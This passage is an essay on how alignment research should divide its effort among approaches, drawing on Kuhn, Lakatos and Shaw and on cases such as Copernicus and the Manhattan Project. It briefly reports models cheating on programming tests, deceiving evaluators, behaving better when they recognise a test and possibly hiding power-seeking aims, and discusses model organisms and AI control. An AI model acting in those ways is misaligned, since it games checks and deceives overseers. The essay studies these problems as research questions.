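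Musgrave (1976), in *Method or Madness?*, tried to defend Lakatos's methodology against Feyerabend's anarchism by applying its advice to the scientific community. Individuals may work on whatever they like, but the community should put more effort into progressive programmes than into degenerating ones. This answers Feyerabend's charge that the standards are empty, because it rules out some ways of dividing effort without requiring anyone to predict when a programme will recover. The rule doesn't settle how large the shares should be, or whether a degenerating programme should get any effort at all.

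In Kitcher's simpler model, with 100 researchers, k = 0.05 and a favourite whose prospects are 0.6, a rival should get some researchers if its prospects are above about 0.004. Very few programmes that anyone still defends have prospects that low. With k = 0.005, however, a rival should get none unless its prospects are above 0.36. Feyerabend's tolerance therefore suits a field with enough people to exhaust its best ideas, while Lakatos's severity suits one that is too small for its problem.

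When a programme gets too little support, the field can also lose people who understand it, which these models leave out. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, discuss Kuhn's view that learning a new paradigm is like learning a language by living among its speakers. Kuhn thought that scientists who do this usually end up converted, often without deciding to, and so judge every theory from inside the new paradigm. Šešelja and Straßer think that scientists can learn to understand a rival without being converted to it, as historians do. They can then judge that it deserves work even if they don't intend to do that work themselves.

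If that is right, a field could have most of its people on one approach and still make fair decisions about the others, as long as enough of those people understood the alternatives. But that understanding is hard to maintain when nobody is working on the alternatives. Ten researchers on a neglected approach may make little progress, but if the favourite fails, they will be able to say which of the old problems are still open and train newcomers to work on them.

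## Can alignment research wait for acceptance before it consolidates?

Alignment researchers who call their field preparadigmatic usually hope it will one day consolidate, so that most of them share the same problems, methods and standards. Kuhn, whose ideas lie behind the word, thought this happens before anyone has shown which approach is correct. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that a paradigm gains its status by dealing better than its competitors with a few problems that people in the field consider acute, even if it solves none of them completely. At first its success is largely a promise, which scientists see in a few unfinished examples.

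Šešelja and Straßer quote the passages in which Kuhn applies this idea to scientific revolutions. He argued that there would be very few revolutions if scientists judged every new paradigm only on the problems it had already solved. They have to decide which paradigm should guide research on problems that neither the old nor the new one has solved, and that decision depends "less on past achievement than on future promise". Kuhn added that people who decide early can only do so on faith.

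Kuhn exaggerated the role of faith. Scientists can tell whether a new theory suggests experiments or has a precise analogy behind it, even if they don't yet know whether it is true. Kuhn later wrote that the usual criteria for judging theories, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, are most needed in the earliest stages. He regarded them as values that people can share but apply differently, so they don't dictate a single choice.

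Kuhn's account also doesn't support moving most of a field to a new approach straight away. As Šešelja and Straßer read him, a few people take up a paradigm first, sometimes because it appeals to their taste, and he admitted that such people have often been misled. If they develop it far enough, they produce arguments that win over others, and the whole community accepts it only later. Many of the recruits therefore join when there are results to argue about but no proof. A field that followed this pattern would consolidate before the whole community accepted the approach, but not on the first supporters' enthusiasm alone.

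### Copernicus's bet

One of Kuhn's examples was the choice sixteenth-century astronomers faced between Ptolemy's Earth-centred system and Copernicus's Sun-centred one. According to Kuhn, they disagreed because they interpreted and weighed shared values differently. Copernicus's system gave a simpler account of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, for example, while Ptolemy's agreed better with the physics of the time. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that the astronomers disagreed less about how good the two systems were than about which would be fruitful to work on.

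When Copernicus began, he had not yet built a Sun-centred system to compare with Ptolemy's. Ptolemy's was probably the best available, even by Copernicus's own standards. He abandoned it because he thought that further repairs were unlikely to make it both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting from a different arrangement of the planets.

After Copernicus published his system in 1543, the theories available to astronomers were still unfinished. Many astronomers agreed that his system was better for doing without the equant, an off-centre point that Ptolemy's followers used to account for a planet's uneven speed. They also agreed that it clashed with accepted physics, which explained why stones fall by supposing that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. They differed over what to do next. Astronomers at Wittenberg tried to use the new techniques in an Earth-centred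 system, and Jean-Baptiste Morin later tried the same with Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits. Others, including Galileo, worked on a physics in which the Earth could move.

Lichtenstein grants that belief still matters when choosing which system to develop. An astronomer who is sure that the Earth is at the center has some reason to expect more from Ptolemy's system. But that confidence is only one consideration, and people who share it may still choose differently.

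Many astronomers thus used some of Copernicus's techniques without accepting his theory. They did not know whether the techniques depended on the theory, and they investigated this by trying to separate the two. Alignment researchers can do the same with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which may help them find faults even if the theory behind the tools is wrong.

The comparison is less helpful about timing. The planets were already in the sky, so astronomers could keep comparing both systems with observations for as long as it took. Alignment researchers can observe today's models, but many worry more about AI systems that don't exist yet.

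### What would it take to accept an alignment approach?

Acceptance is also harder to reach in alignment than in astronomy, because it usually means relying on a method to prevent harm. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that while most AI research shows that a system can do something, a safety claim has to show that a system will not do something, even when hostile users or unfamiliar conditions push it to. Navaie adds that where a single failure could be catastrophic, researchers need to know how bad the worst case is, which an average score may hide.

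A method that works 99.9 per cent of the time would be excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the remaining 0.1 per cent may be what matters. Even to be 95 per cent confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand cases, a team needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without one.

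Navaie offers the aviation figure only as an analogy, because nobody has the failure statistics needed to make such a target meaningful for AI. The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble later use. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it breaks that assumption, however many tests it passes.

Current practice is far from this standard. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only four reported worst-case results or results under attack, though nine discussed the limits of their findings. Only one person classified the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Even that would be low for a field whose results are supposed to justify releasing powerful systems.

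Researchers could improve these figures by checking one another's work more often. But Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because there is effectively no limit to what people might ask of it or how it might respond. A field that waited for complete assurance before consolidating would never consolidate. Navaie proposes more modest rules, which govern how researchers document safety claims and how others check and rely on them, but leave researchers free to study an approach that nobody should yet rely on.

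Even a less demanding standard of acceptance has a timing problem. *Disagreements about Alignment*, a post from around 2022, contrasts the field with ordinary science, where rival frameworks usually predict different results that scientists can test. Two alignment frameworks may disagree only about AI systems at least as capable as people, which nobody had built when the post appeared. The post adds that developers may have to align the first such system on the first attempt.

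If that is right, the only direct test of an approach comes when people already need it to work. Training researchers and building tools take years, so a field that assigned its people only after the test would be too late. Waiting also has consequences, because researchers have to work on something in the meantime and will spread themselves among approaches for whatever reasons they happen to have.

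### What can present models show?

This argument is weaker if today's models already provide good evidence about later ones. *Disagreements about Alignment* describes a range of opinion on this. People at one end think a method that aligns weaker systems will also align stronger ones, in which case alignment is much like any other science. People at the other end think success on weaker systems provides no evidence about stronger ones. Most researchers fall somewhere between, and the post calls this disagreement perhaps the biggest barrier to putting the field on a sound footing.

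Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) looks back at the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results. It was not obvious beforehand that they could keep models aligned as this training expanded, and some early results were worrying. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, nevertheless thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. But he told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that this does not mean it has been solved.

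According to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, much alignment work resembles ordinary sciences such as biology, physics or computer science, where experiments correct mistakes and people have a decent record of judging results. That supports accepting some findings about today's networks, even if later networks turn out to be different.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for Anthropic's staff in 2025, describes most current large language models as pretty well aligned but gives three reasons for doubt about later ones. People could still check what current models had done by reading a record of it, so nobody had yet had to oversee systems they could not understand. Developers had found models with bad motives, but had caught them easily because the models wrote out their reasoning in plain view. And models had received little training on long real-world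 tasks, such as running a company, which might teach them to seek power and hide their aims.

The same essay gives an example of a question about the future that evidence from present models has partly settled. At the start of 2024, its author put the chance of catastrophe from pre-training alone at 5 to 10 per cent. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the fear was that a large enough model would come out of it with harmful goals of its own. Developers then trained much larger models without this happening, and the author lowered the estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent.

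Passing a test on present models should raise confidence in an approach less if approaches that will fail later would often pass it too. Suppose researchers think an approach has a 50% chance of continuing to work as models improve, and they can choose between an ordinary test and a harder one.

| | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the approach will keep working | 0.95 | 0.95 |
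| Chance of passing if it will fail later | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Confidence after a pass | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Confidence after a failure | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Passing the ordinary test barely raises confidence in an approach, because most approaches that will fail later pass it too. Passing the harder test raises confidence much more, to 0.76. That is too low to justify releasing a dangerous system, but it could be a good reason to give the approach more researchers. Pessimists can accept the arithmetic and reply that 0.30 is far too low an estimate of how often approaches that will fail later pass the harder test. If those approaches pass as often as ones that will keep working, passing is no evidence that an approach will keep working.

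Researchers therefore need tests that use present models to expose approaches that would fail later. One way to get them is to build model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults. The Anthropic essay recommends building some that learn to hide bad aims through long tasks, before such models appear by accident. It suggests that the best evidence for a future training method will probably come from trials like these. These trials can't establish that the method works on a more capable system, but they can help the field choose between approaches several years before such a system exists.

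### What should a field ask for instead of proof?

If researchers can't wait for acceptance, they need some other standard for deciding when to gather around an approach. In 2022 several of them argued about what that standard should be. Adam Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, would not have bet on any alignment proposal then available, yet thought the field was making progress. He argued that researchers often solve hard problems by correcting and combining ideas that were wrong. For example, he doubted one approach's assumption that different minds would arrive at the same basic concepts, but he valued the approach for clarifying what it would mean for an AI system to share human values.

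Shimi wanted a lot of this kind of work, in which researchers pursue an approach without accepting it. He also thought that each way of looking at a problem yields less new evidence as more people adopt it. He therefore disliked a question researchers sometimes asked one another, "Who would you like ten copies of?", because ten people with the same strengths would find much the same things.

Commenters on the post raised good objections. One said that many great ideas looked like garbage at first, but so did many bad ones. Shimi's historical examples, including Copernicus's, are ideas that succeeded, so they are little help in recognising such ideas beforehand. The same commenter added that a mistaken idea in physics may turn out to solve some other problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve alignment itself. Another wanted at least a few people to look for a proof that the problem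 has no solution, since researchers who assume it has one may divide their effort badly.

In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Richard Ngo (2022) asked for more than productive mistakes. He wanted people who propose an alignment technique to identify the part of it that is surprising or insightful enough to work even if alignment turns out to be difficult. This would save other people time. Ngo had once struggled for a long time to work out why he disagreed with a line of research, and would have known immediately if its supporters had stated the key assumption.

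Shimi replied that Ngo's test was too strict. Charles Darwin's insight looks compelling now because we know the finished theory, Shimi argued, but turning it into that theory took decades of further work, and many of the steps towards such theories would have failed the test. Ngo partly agreed, and wrote that he would be satisfied if researchers distinguished between having an idea that might plausibly solve the problem and having made little progress but knowing of nothing better.

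Researchers in either position may have good reason to continue, but the difference matters when they ask others to join them. A team of five needs only a reasonable hope of learning something, while people who want most of the field to work on their approach should be able to say which central difficulty they expect it to overcome, and why. Ngo's question is therefore too demanding as a condition for starting research, but fair to ask before concentrating the field on one approach.

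John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has been more concerned with whether the field is gathering around the right problems. He has advised people in a field without a paradigm to put a lot of effort into explaining their assumptions, tools and plans, so that ideas spread and a paradigm can eventually form. Others object that explanation doesn't create a paradigm. They think researchers adopt a new way of thinking when somebody uses it to solve a problem that even its critics consider important, so it would be better to find out which problems rival groups care about and try to solve some of them.

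Kuhn's account favours the second view, since he thought paradigms win support by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. The second view also doesn't require anyone to accept a rival's assumptions in advance. An oversight researcher who doubts the theory behind an interpretability tool may still be impressed if the tool finds sabotage that every other method missed. But some explanation has to come first, because researchers can't try to solve one another's problems until they understand them.

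Visible success can also draw people towards the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argued that newcomers tend to drift from hard problems towards easy ones. He imagines a researcher called Carol, who notices that a system able to tamper with its own sensors could make some failures undetectable. This would deprive her of the feedback she needs to improve her methods, and she flinches away from the difficulty. If many people do this, the field could consolidate around problems it knows how to solve, whether or not solving them would make later systems safe.

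Wentworth therefore seems to judge an approach partly by what it will lead to. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* reports a conversation in which he guessed that his own work was perhaps three paradigms away from the right one, but thought it would probably lead closer. The post also describes an argument about AI control, which tries to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Supporters of control thought it could help soon, while Wentworth doubted that it would lead to anything better. The post's author was unsure of remembering this argument correctly. Whether an approach will lead to better ones is a fair question, but answering it takes the same kind of foresight as judging promise.

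A commenter on that post suggested an easier check, which is whether a line of research depends on its supporters being right about many things or gets much of its value from discovering where they are wrong. By this standard, a model organism on which its makers' favourite method fails is a success. A field can concentrate on research of the second kind with much less evidence that its assumptions are correct.

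*Disagreements about Alignment* calls for researchers to agree on whether each approach, if it succeeded, would make a real contribution to aligning a very capable system. It does not call for them to pursue similar research or agree on which approach is most promising. In terms of expected gain, they would agree on the value of success but could still disagree about its probability.

People can work on this now by writing down the assumptions that connect an approach to its goal and asking critics to attack them. The post cites Stuart Armstrong's work on a plan to infer people's values from their behaviour. Armstrong argued that an observer could attribute any values to a person, given suitable assumptions about how that person makes decisions. If he is right, the plan needs some further source of information to succeed, and researchers could learn this without waiting for a powerful AI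 system.

Whether people agree that an oversight method's success would help depends on how they define success. If success means working on every available model, pessimists will deny that it helps with later ones. If it also requires working on those later models, everyone will agree that it would help, but only because the definition nearly guarantees it. Asking whether success would help is useful only when supporters describe a result they could achieve in the next few years and explain why it would still matter afterwards.

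### Do philosophers' ideas about pursuit apply?

These arguments often resemble philosophers' arguments about pursuit, but alignment researchers and philosophers seldom refer to each other. Nobody seems to have used that philosophical work to compare approaches to alignment. Fischer's September 2026 survey takes its examples mainly from physics, and Curtis-Trudel and colleagues were interested in AI as a tool for other sciences.

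The closest work is about how alignment researchers can gain knowledge. *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, a series of posts, examines which ways of gaining knowledge look promising in the field and what they assume. *No one size fit all epistemic strategy* warns against copying physics, whose success it attributes partly to most physical problems being unusually easy to investigate. Both could inform a judgement of promise, but neither provides a method for dividing researchers among approaches. Applying Laudan's or Whitt's criteria to alignment therefore means extending them to a field where nobody has tested them.

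Some alignment researchers think Kuhn is the wrong guide for their field. He wrote mostly about people trying to understand nature, who may disagree even about what counts as an explanation, whereas alignment researchers are trying to build something. On this view, they largely agree that they want a powerful AI system that is good for people, and are unsure only about how to build it.

Eric Drexler raised a similar objection in the comments on Ngo's essay, writing that alignment is an engineering task. Spaceflight was a hard problem, but engineers solved it without any special insight. Computers progressed from vacuum tubes to microscopic circuits because engineers improved many components and combined them. In such cases it is a mistake to ask which part solved the hard problem. If Drexler is right, a proposal could fail Ngo's test and still be an essential part of the solution.

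It is less clear that alignment researchers agree about their goals. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) finds several ideas of alignment in the research literature, which come from different fears about AI and different moral outlooks. It argues that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and damage it in another. For example, a company might make its model follow instructions much more faithfully. Someone who fears that AI systems will escape human control may call that progress, while someone who fears what the people giving the instructions might do may think it makes matters worse.

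Large engineering projects can still show when people concentrate their efforts. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has drawn a scale that compares how difficult alignment might be with the difficulty of past problems, including the steam engine and the Apollo programme. Inventors improved steam engines for about a century before anyone had a good theory of how they turned heat into work. They could do so because a failed engine could hurt people nearby, but others could still build a better one. If alignment is like this, researchers can learn by trial and error and don't need to settle on one approach early.

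The Apollo programme concentrated on one method before showing that it worked. In 1962 NASA chose a plan for reaching the Moon that required two spacecraft to dock in lunar orbit, although nobody had yet docked two spacecraft anywhere. But its engineers already accepted the physics of orbits, and they could practise docking near the Earth before trying it at the Moon. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how more capable AI systems will behave, and they don't know how closely their practice resembles the real task.

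*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) uses Olah's scale to judge how far the field has come. It reviews progress against a well-known list of difficulties written in 2022, before most researchers had started thinking about how to align language models. A comparison with past projects can give some idea of how much work remains, but it can't show which approach researchers should work on.

The engineering view also supports a single approach less than the example of Apollo suggests. A spacecraft needs engines, guidance and heat shields, and nobody would put most of the engineers on whichever looked most promising. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recommends work in nine areas, including interpretability, scalable oversight and control. It treats control as a second layer of defence in case the problems in the other areas remain unsolved. If alignment approaches are like the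 parts of a spacecraft, their researchers should agree on how the parts fit together, and the field should add people wherever a missing part is holding up the rest.

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) makes a similar proposal. It describes a field split between people who study how models behave and people who study what happens inside them, with little communication between the two. It calls for more open models and shared resources, but also for deliberately different methods, because a system that relies on similar methods throughout may be "doomed to success". A test that shares the assumptions of the training it checks would probably pass whatever the training produced.

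The field can therefore begin to consolidate in some ways without accepting any approach. Researchers can share model organisms, agree on what they mean by alignment in a given experiment, and check one another's results. Most of that work will keep its value if they later change their minds about which approach is best. Moving most researchers onto one approach is riskier, because some of what they learn and build for it will be useless if it fails.

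## Does urgency lower the bar for concentration or raise it?

If AI systems that could do great harm may arrive within a few years, alignment researchers don't have time to try everything, which is a reason for most of them to work on whatever looks best now. But they would also have little time to recover from a wrong choice, and that favors keeping several approaches going. The weight of each reason depends on whether anyone can tell which approach is best. Jamie Shaw doubts that funders usually can, but he makes an exception for research with a deadline.

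### When can anyone rank proposals?

Shaw calls research urgent if people need its results by a certain time, as they need a vaccine during a pandemic. Research without such a deadline is luxury science, though it may still be useful. Fischer mentions Shaw's example of experiments on Hawking radiation, which black holes are predicted to emit. Shaw's equivalence principle, that all proposals are equally promising, applies only to luxury science. He thinks reviewers of urgent science can tell which proposals are more promising.

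Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, sets out the argument for this principle, which Shaw took from Feyerabend. Reviewers can judge a proposal only by the theories and methods they accept today. The proposed research, or other people's work in the meantime, may change those theories, so the reviewers may be using a standard that scientists will later discard. Galileo's research, for example, did not fit what scholars accepted when he began it.

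Short-term predictions are easier because less changes, as Shaw (2022) illustrates in *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction*. The discharge lamps that were lighting roads by about 1940 depended on atomic theory that physicists worked out between 1900 and 1912. Nobody in 1900 could have supported that work for the sake of street lighting, because they would have had to foresee both the physics and mass motoring. But engineers can say whether a cost-effective battery for commercial planes is possible within five years, because the safety rules, the chemistry and the market are unlikely to change much by then.

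Wanting a result soon doesn't make it predictable. Shaw counts research as urgent only if there is a moral case for having the result soon, the necessary people and equipment are available, and scientists can expect to get the result in time. He imagines a president who demands, by next Saturday, a bomb that harms only foreign spies, which is an urgent need that no funder can do anything to meet.

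The equivalence principle seems too strong even for luxury science. Virmajoki points out that governments pay for fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion power will ever make commercial sense, because the experiments have a good chance of showing whether it will. An experiment can therefore be judged without predicting its result. Molinari (2026) argued in a conference talk that the principle is absurd when taken as advice, and proposed a way to recognise worthless research: few people work on it, its goals hardly overlap with anyone else's, and it has few achievable benefits for other fields.

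### How well do reviewers predict success?

Shaw relies on studies in which reviewers' scores predicted success for about five years but not beyond, and even over shorter periods scores predict success only moderately well. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, reviewed 48 studies, about half of them American. Reviewers' decisions had at least some predictive value in 91 per cent of the studies that compared funded and unfunded work, and in 71 per cent of those that did not. Many of the effects were small. Gallo and Glisson also looked at 227 four-year biomedical grants of about $1 million each, which reviewers had scored from 1 (best) to 5. A third of the projects published nothing. Their median score was 1.9, hardly worse than the 1.7 of the projects that did publish.

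Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health. *Does peer review choose the best science?* explains that they left out rejected proposals because funding itself probably makes researchers more productive. The grants with the best scores led to the most papers, citations and patents, according to The Scientist's *Study*. But the correlation disappeared when other researchers removed the weaker proposals from the same data to match how few proposals now get funded. Gallo and Glisson think reviewers can tell good projects from poor ones but not great ones from good ones.

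That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to justify concentration by ranking approaches. The difficult choice in alignment is between several approaches that informed people take seriously, and reviewers seem to be worst at such choices. Citations are also a doubtful measure of success in alignment, since a method could gather thousands and still fail on the first system that tried to defeat it. Li and Agha counted only papers published within five years of a grant's approval, so they would have missed a discovery that took ten years.

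### Does alignment have a well-defined need?

Shaw thinks success is easier to predict when research has a deadline, while Fischer thinks a well-defined need is what makes it easier. Fischer objects that foundational research has deadlines too. If a project will produce nothing for decades, few researchers will join it, and it may end before it produces anything. Particle physicists worry, for example, that if no new machine follows the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists will have no experiments to train on.

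For a lot of research the two explanations make the same predictions, since work with a near deadline often has a clear aim as well. They make different predictions for alignment, which has a deadline of sorts but no agreed aim. Researchers want reliable methods before AI systems become too capable for people to oversee, but they disagree about what the methods would have to achieve. If Shaw is right, reviewers should be able to rank alignment proposals that will finish within five years, whereas if Fischer is right, a short timetable won't help much until somebody states the aim more precisely. Gallo and Glisson's figures don't show which explanation is correct, because they don't separate proposals with short timetables from proposals with clear aims.

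One of Shaw's own examples seems to favour Fischer. Climate change has forced millions of people to leave their homes, and governments need research on where these refugees should go. If the countries that caused most of the warming should take them, the useful research traces particular floods and droughts to past emissions. If refugees should go wherever they will get the best support, governments need better models of immigration instead. Shaw thinks scientists could probably finish the immigration models in time, but is unsure about the research on causes. So people who agree that a problem is urgent may still be unable to rank the research on it, because they haven't agreed on what would solve it.

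Alignment has the same difficulty, but some tasks within it are much clearer. Getting today's models to report their mistakes more often probably meets all of Shaw's conditions, so researchers can rank proposals for doing it. Making sure a system far more capable than its overseers stays safe may be more important, but nobody can be very confident that the necessary knowledge will be available in time. A deadline is therefore a better reason to concentrate on a defined task than on one approach to the whole problem.

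Dropping the vaguer work altogether would be a mistake, though. The COVID-19 vaccines were urgently needed, but *Funding Science in an Uncertain World* (2024) traces them back to fundamental research on messenger RNA, a molecule discovered some 60 years earlier. The people who did that research were pursuing discoveries, recognition and secure jobs. When the pandemic came, others could combine their results at unprecedented speed because the results already existed.

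### Being right and being ready

Under a deadline, an approach must both work and be ready in time. Suppose approach X has a 0.3 chance of working and a 0.9 chance of being ready within five years, while approach Y has a 0.6 chance of working but only a 0.3 chance of being ready by then.

X: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

Y: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

X is the better bet, although someone who asked only which approach was more likely to be correct would choose Y.

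If the deadline is instead ten years away, X is certain to be ready, but its chance of success rises only to 0.30 because it probably won't work even when ready. If Y now has a 0.8 chance of being ready, its chance of success rises to 0.48. Y is more likely to succeed than X once Y's chance of being ready passes 0.5, however much time X gets.

Nobody knows the deadline for alignment, so suppose five years and ten years are equally likely. Assume also that at most one approach can work, as in Kitcher's models, and that half the field does as much in ten years as the whole field does in five. If half the field works on each approach for only five years, X has a 0.6 chance of being ready and Y has a 0.1 chance.

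| | Five-year deadline | Ten-year deadline | Either, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on X | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| Everyone on Y | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Half on each | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.345 |
| Everyone on X for five years, then on Y | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

A field that knew its deadline would do better to put everyone on one approach, X if it had five years and Y if it had ten, than to divide evenly between them. If it doesn't know which deadline it faces, dividing evenly beats staying with either approach throughout, as long as the chance of the shorter deadline is between about a third and five sixths. So a short deadline can justify putting a whole field on an approach that will probably fail, while uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to keep working on both.

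The best plan in the table is to work on X first and then, if there is still time, on Y. But that works only if people can later resume Y where they left off. If Y's specialists have left by then, and the late start leaves Y with a 0.1 chance of being ready, the plan's average falls to 0.30 and the even split is better again.

Some work also takes a fixed amount of time, no matter how many resources it gets. Shaw mentions a study of how refugees settle in Australia that required five years of data. If Y requires similar work, such as watching how models behave over years of use, a small team should start now, and moving most of the other people to X will slow Y only slightly. Virmajoki similarly advises that, since we can't predict the future of science, we should map several possible futures, including some that seem unlikely, and ask which research would prepare us for each.

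### Four ways to enrich uranium

The scientists who began the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, didn't know their deadline either. They feared Germany would get a bomb first. One kind of bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so they had to separate atoms that differed in weight by only about 1 per cent.

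In the spring of 1942, scientists in the American atomic bomb programme were considering three ways of separating uranium-235, along with two ways of making plutonium, which would also work in a bomb. James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, thought the five about equally promising. But he expected unforeseen delays to make some of them six months or a year slower than others, and warned that anyone who dropped some of them at that point might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He and his colleagues recommended going ahead with all five.

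In November 1942 they narrowed the list by dropping centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards, because engineers were struggling to make them run reliably. They went ahead with gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through a porous barrier that lighter molecules cross slightly faster, although nobody had yet made a good enough barrier. They also went ahead with the electromagnetic method, which uses magnets to bend the paths of lighter and heavier atoms by different amounts. The plants for these two methods cost about a billion dollars, roughly half of the programme's total spending.

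Both plants had serious delays. In 1944 the programme added thermal diffusion, which separates the atoms in a liquid between a hot surface and a cold one. The programme's leaders had earlier passed over this method because it was too slow to do the whole job. If they had thought of the methods only as rivals, they would have missed that it could do part of the job. By 1945 the three plants were working in series. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to a little under 0.9 per cent, gaseous diffusion raised it further, and the electromagnetic plant brought it to more than 80 per cent.

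The centrifuge turned out to be rather like approach Y. With more time, engineers made it work, and it is now the standard way to enrich uranium because it uses far less electricity than gaseous diffusion. Dropping it in 1942 was still reasonable, since it probably would not have been ready in time.

The Manhattan Project supports parallel work under an uncertain deadline, but alignment researchers can't simply copy it. Its need was exceptionally well defined. Its scientists could measure how much uranium-235 a sample contained, so they knew which methods were improving, and they already accepted the physics behind all of them. The project also had enormous amounts of money, and a poorer programme that tried to build every plant might not have finished any. No one knows how the project would have gone with fewer methods. The deadline that had justified the expense never arrived, because Germany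 surrendered in May 1945 without having come close to a bomb.

### Who has to work on an urgent problem?

The Manhattan Project's leaders could assign people to methods, but nobody can do that for all of alignment research, so the division of effort depends on what researchers and their employers choose. In *Sins of Inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2021) ask when other people can fairly criticise such choices. In their model, as Fischer describes it, some of the scientists capable of working on an urgent question can have an obligation to do so.

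If none of the scientists who could work on a vaccine during a pandemic did so, one could criticise them. But the obligation falls on "some" scientists, so if enough capable people are already working on alignment, another who prefers to study galaxies has done nothing wrong. Fischer complains that such norms leave a lot open, because a scientist who agrees to help with a pandemic still doesn't know which theory to work on. But they do give a reason against complete concentration. If several questions in alignment are urgent and every capable researcher joins the same approach, some of those questions may have nobody working on them. One could then criticise the field, even if each researcher had chosen a worthwhile project.

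Fischer also points out that scientists can acquire capabilities they lack, though doing so takes resources. Few people may now have the skills to work on a neglected approach, and training more takes time. If the problem is urgent, researchers may have to start training before they know whether those skills will be needed.

DiMarco and Khalifa's model also includes prohibitions on some research, and these can conflict with obligations. Fischer asks what scientists should do if they can develop a vaccine only by harming laboratory animals. Similarly, an alignment team might want to train an AI to deceive people in order to test a lie-detection method, while critics think such an AI is too dangerous to create. Urgency would strengthen the team's case, but DiMarco and Khalifa's model doesn't settle how much danger urgency could justify.

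DiMarco and Khalifa want people outside science to be able to make such criticisms too. Shaw describes how AIDS activists did so with drug trials. Researchers wanted to exclude anything that might confuse the results, but most people with AIDS had other illnesses, so such trials offered them no immediate treatment. Some activists argued that researchers had a moral duty to run trials that would produce treatments sooner, even if the results were less reliable.

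That argument for relying on weaker evidence was a good one for patients who had no better option. An AI company with a doubtful safety method usually has a better option, which is to postpone the release. The company may want to hurry because of a rival's launch date, but that doesn't make the method more likely to work.

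## On what grounds have AI laboratories backed an approach, and dropped it?

An AI company can assign its own alignment researchers to one method, although nobody can do this for the whole field. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved interpretability researchers between lines of work and published their reasons, so we can check whether they waited for proof. The best-documented case is sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Much interpretability research focused on them from 2023, and Google DeepMind stopped prioritizing them in 2025.

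### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers first hoped to understand these numbers one neuron at a time. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

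The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons. For example, a network with two neurons and three concepts could represent a cat as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and a boat as (1, 1). Each neuron responds to two unrelated things, but anyone who knows the code can tell which one is present. The code works only if few concepts occur together, because a cat and a car at the same time would also produce (1, 1), the code for a boat.

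An SAE is a second network that researchers train to recover such a code. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original list from the few that are not:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to identify what those texts have in common. In the example, a good SAE would have one feature each for cats, cars and boats. The list is far longer for a real model, and in one experiment Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a single layer.

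### Why so many researchers worked on them

In 2023, interpreting individual neurons looked hopeless, so researchers had reason to study something else. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them, and the median neuron got 0. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure.

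Success would also have been very valuable. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team took up SAEs because they might provide a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other interpretability problems much easier. Some researchers hoped SAEs would go further and produce a complete and accurate list of the concepts inside a model, which they could check for dangerous ones.

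SAEs were hard to evaluate because researchers did not know which concepts a language model really uses, so they could not check an SAE's features against them. Instead, they compared SAEs by how accurately each rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of features. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but no SAE achieved one, and it was unclear whether a smaller error meant a more useful SAE.

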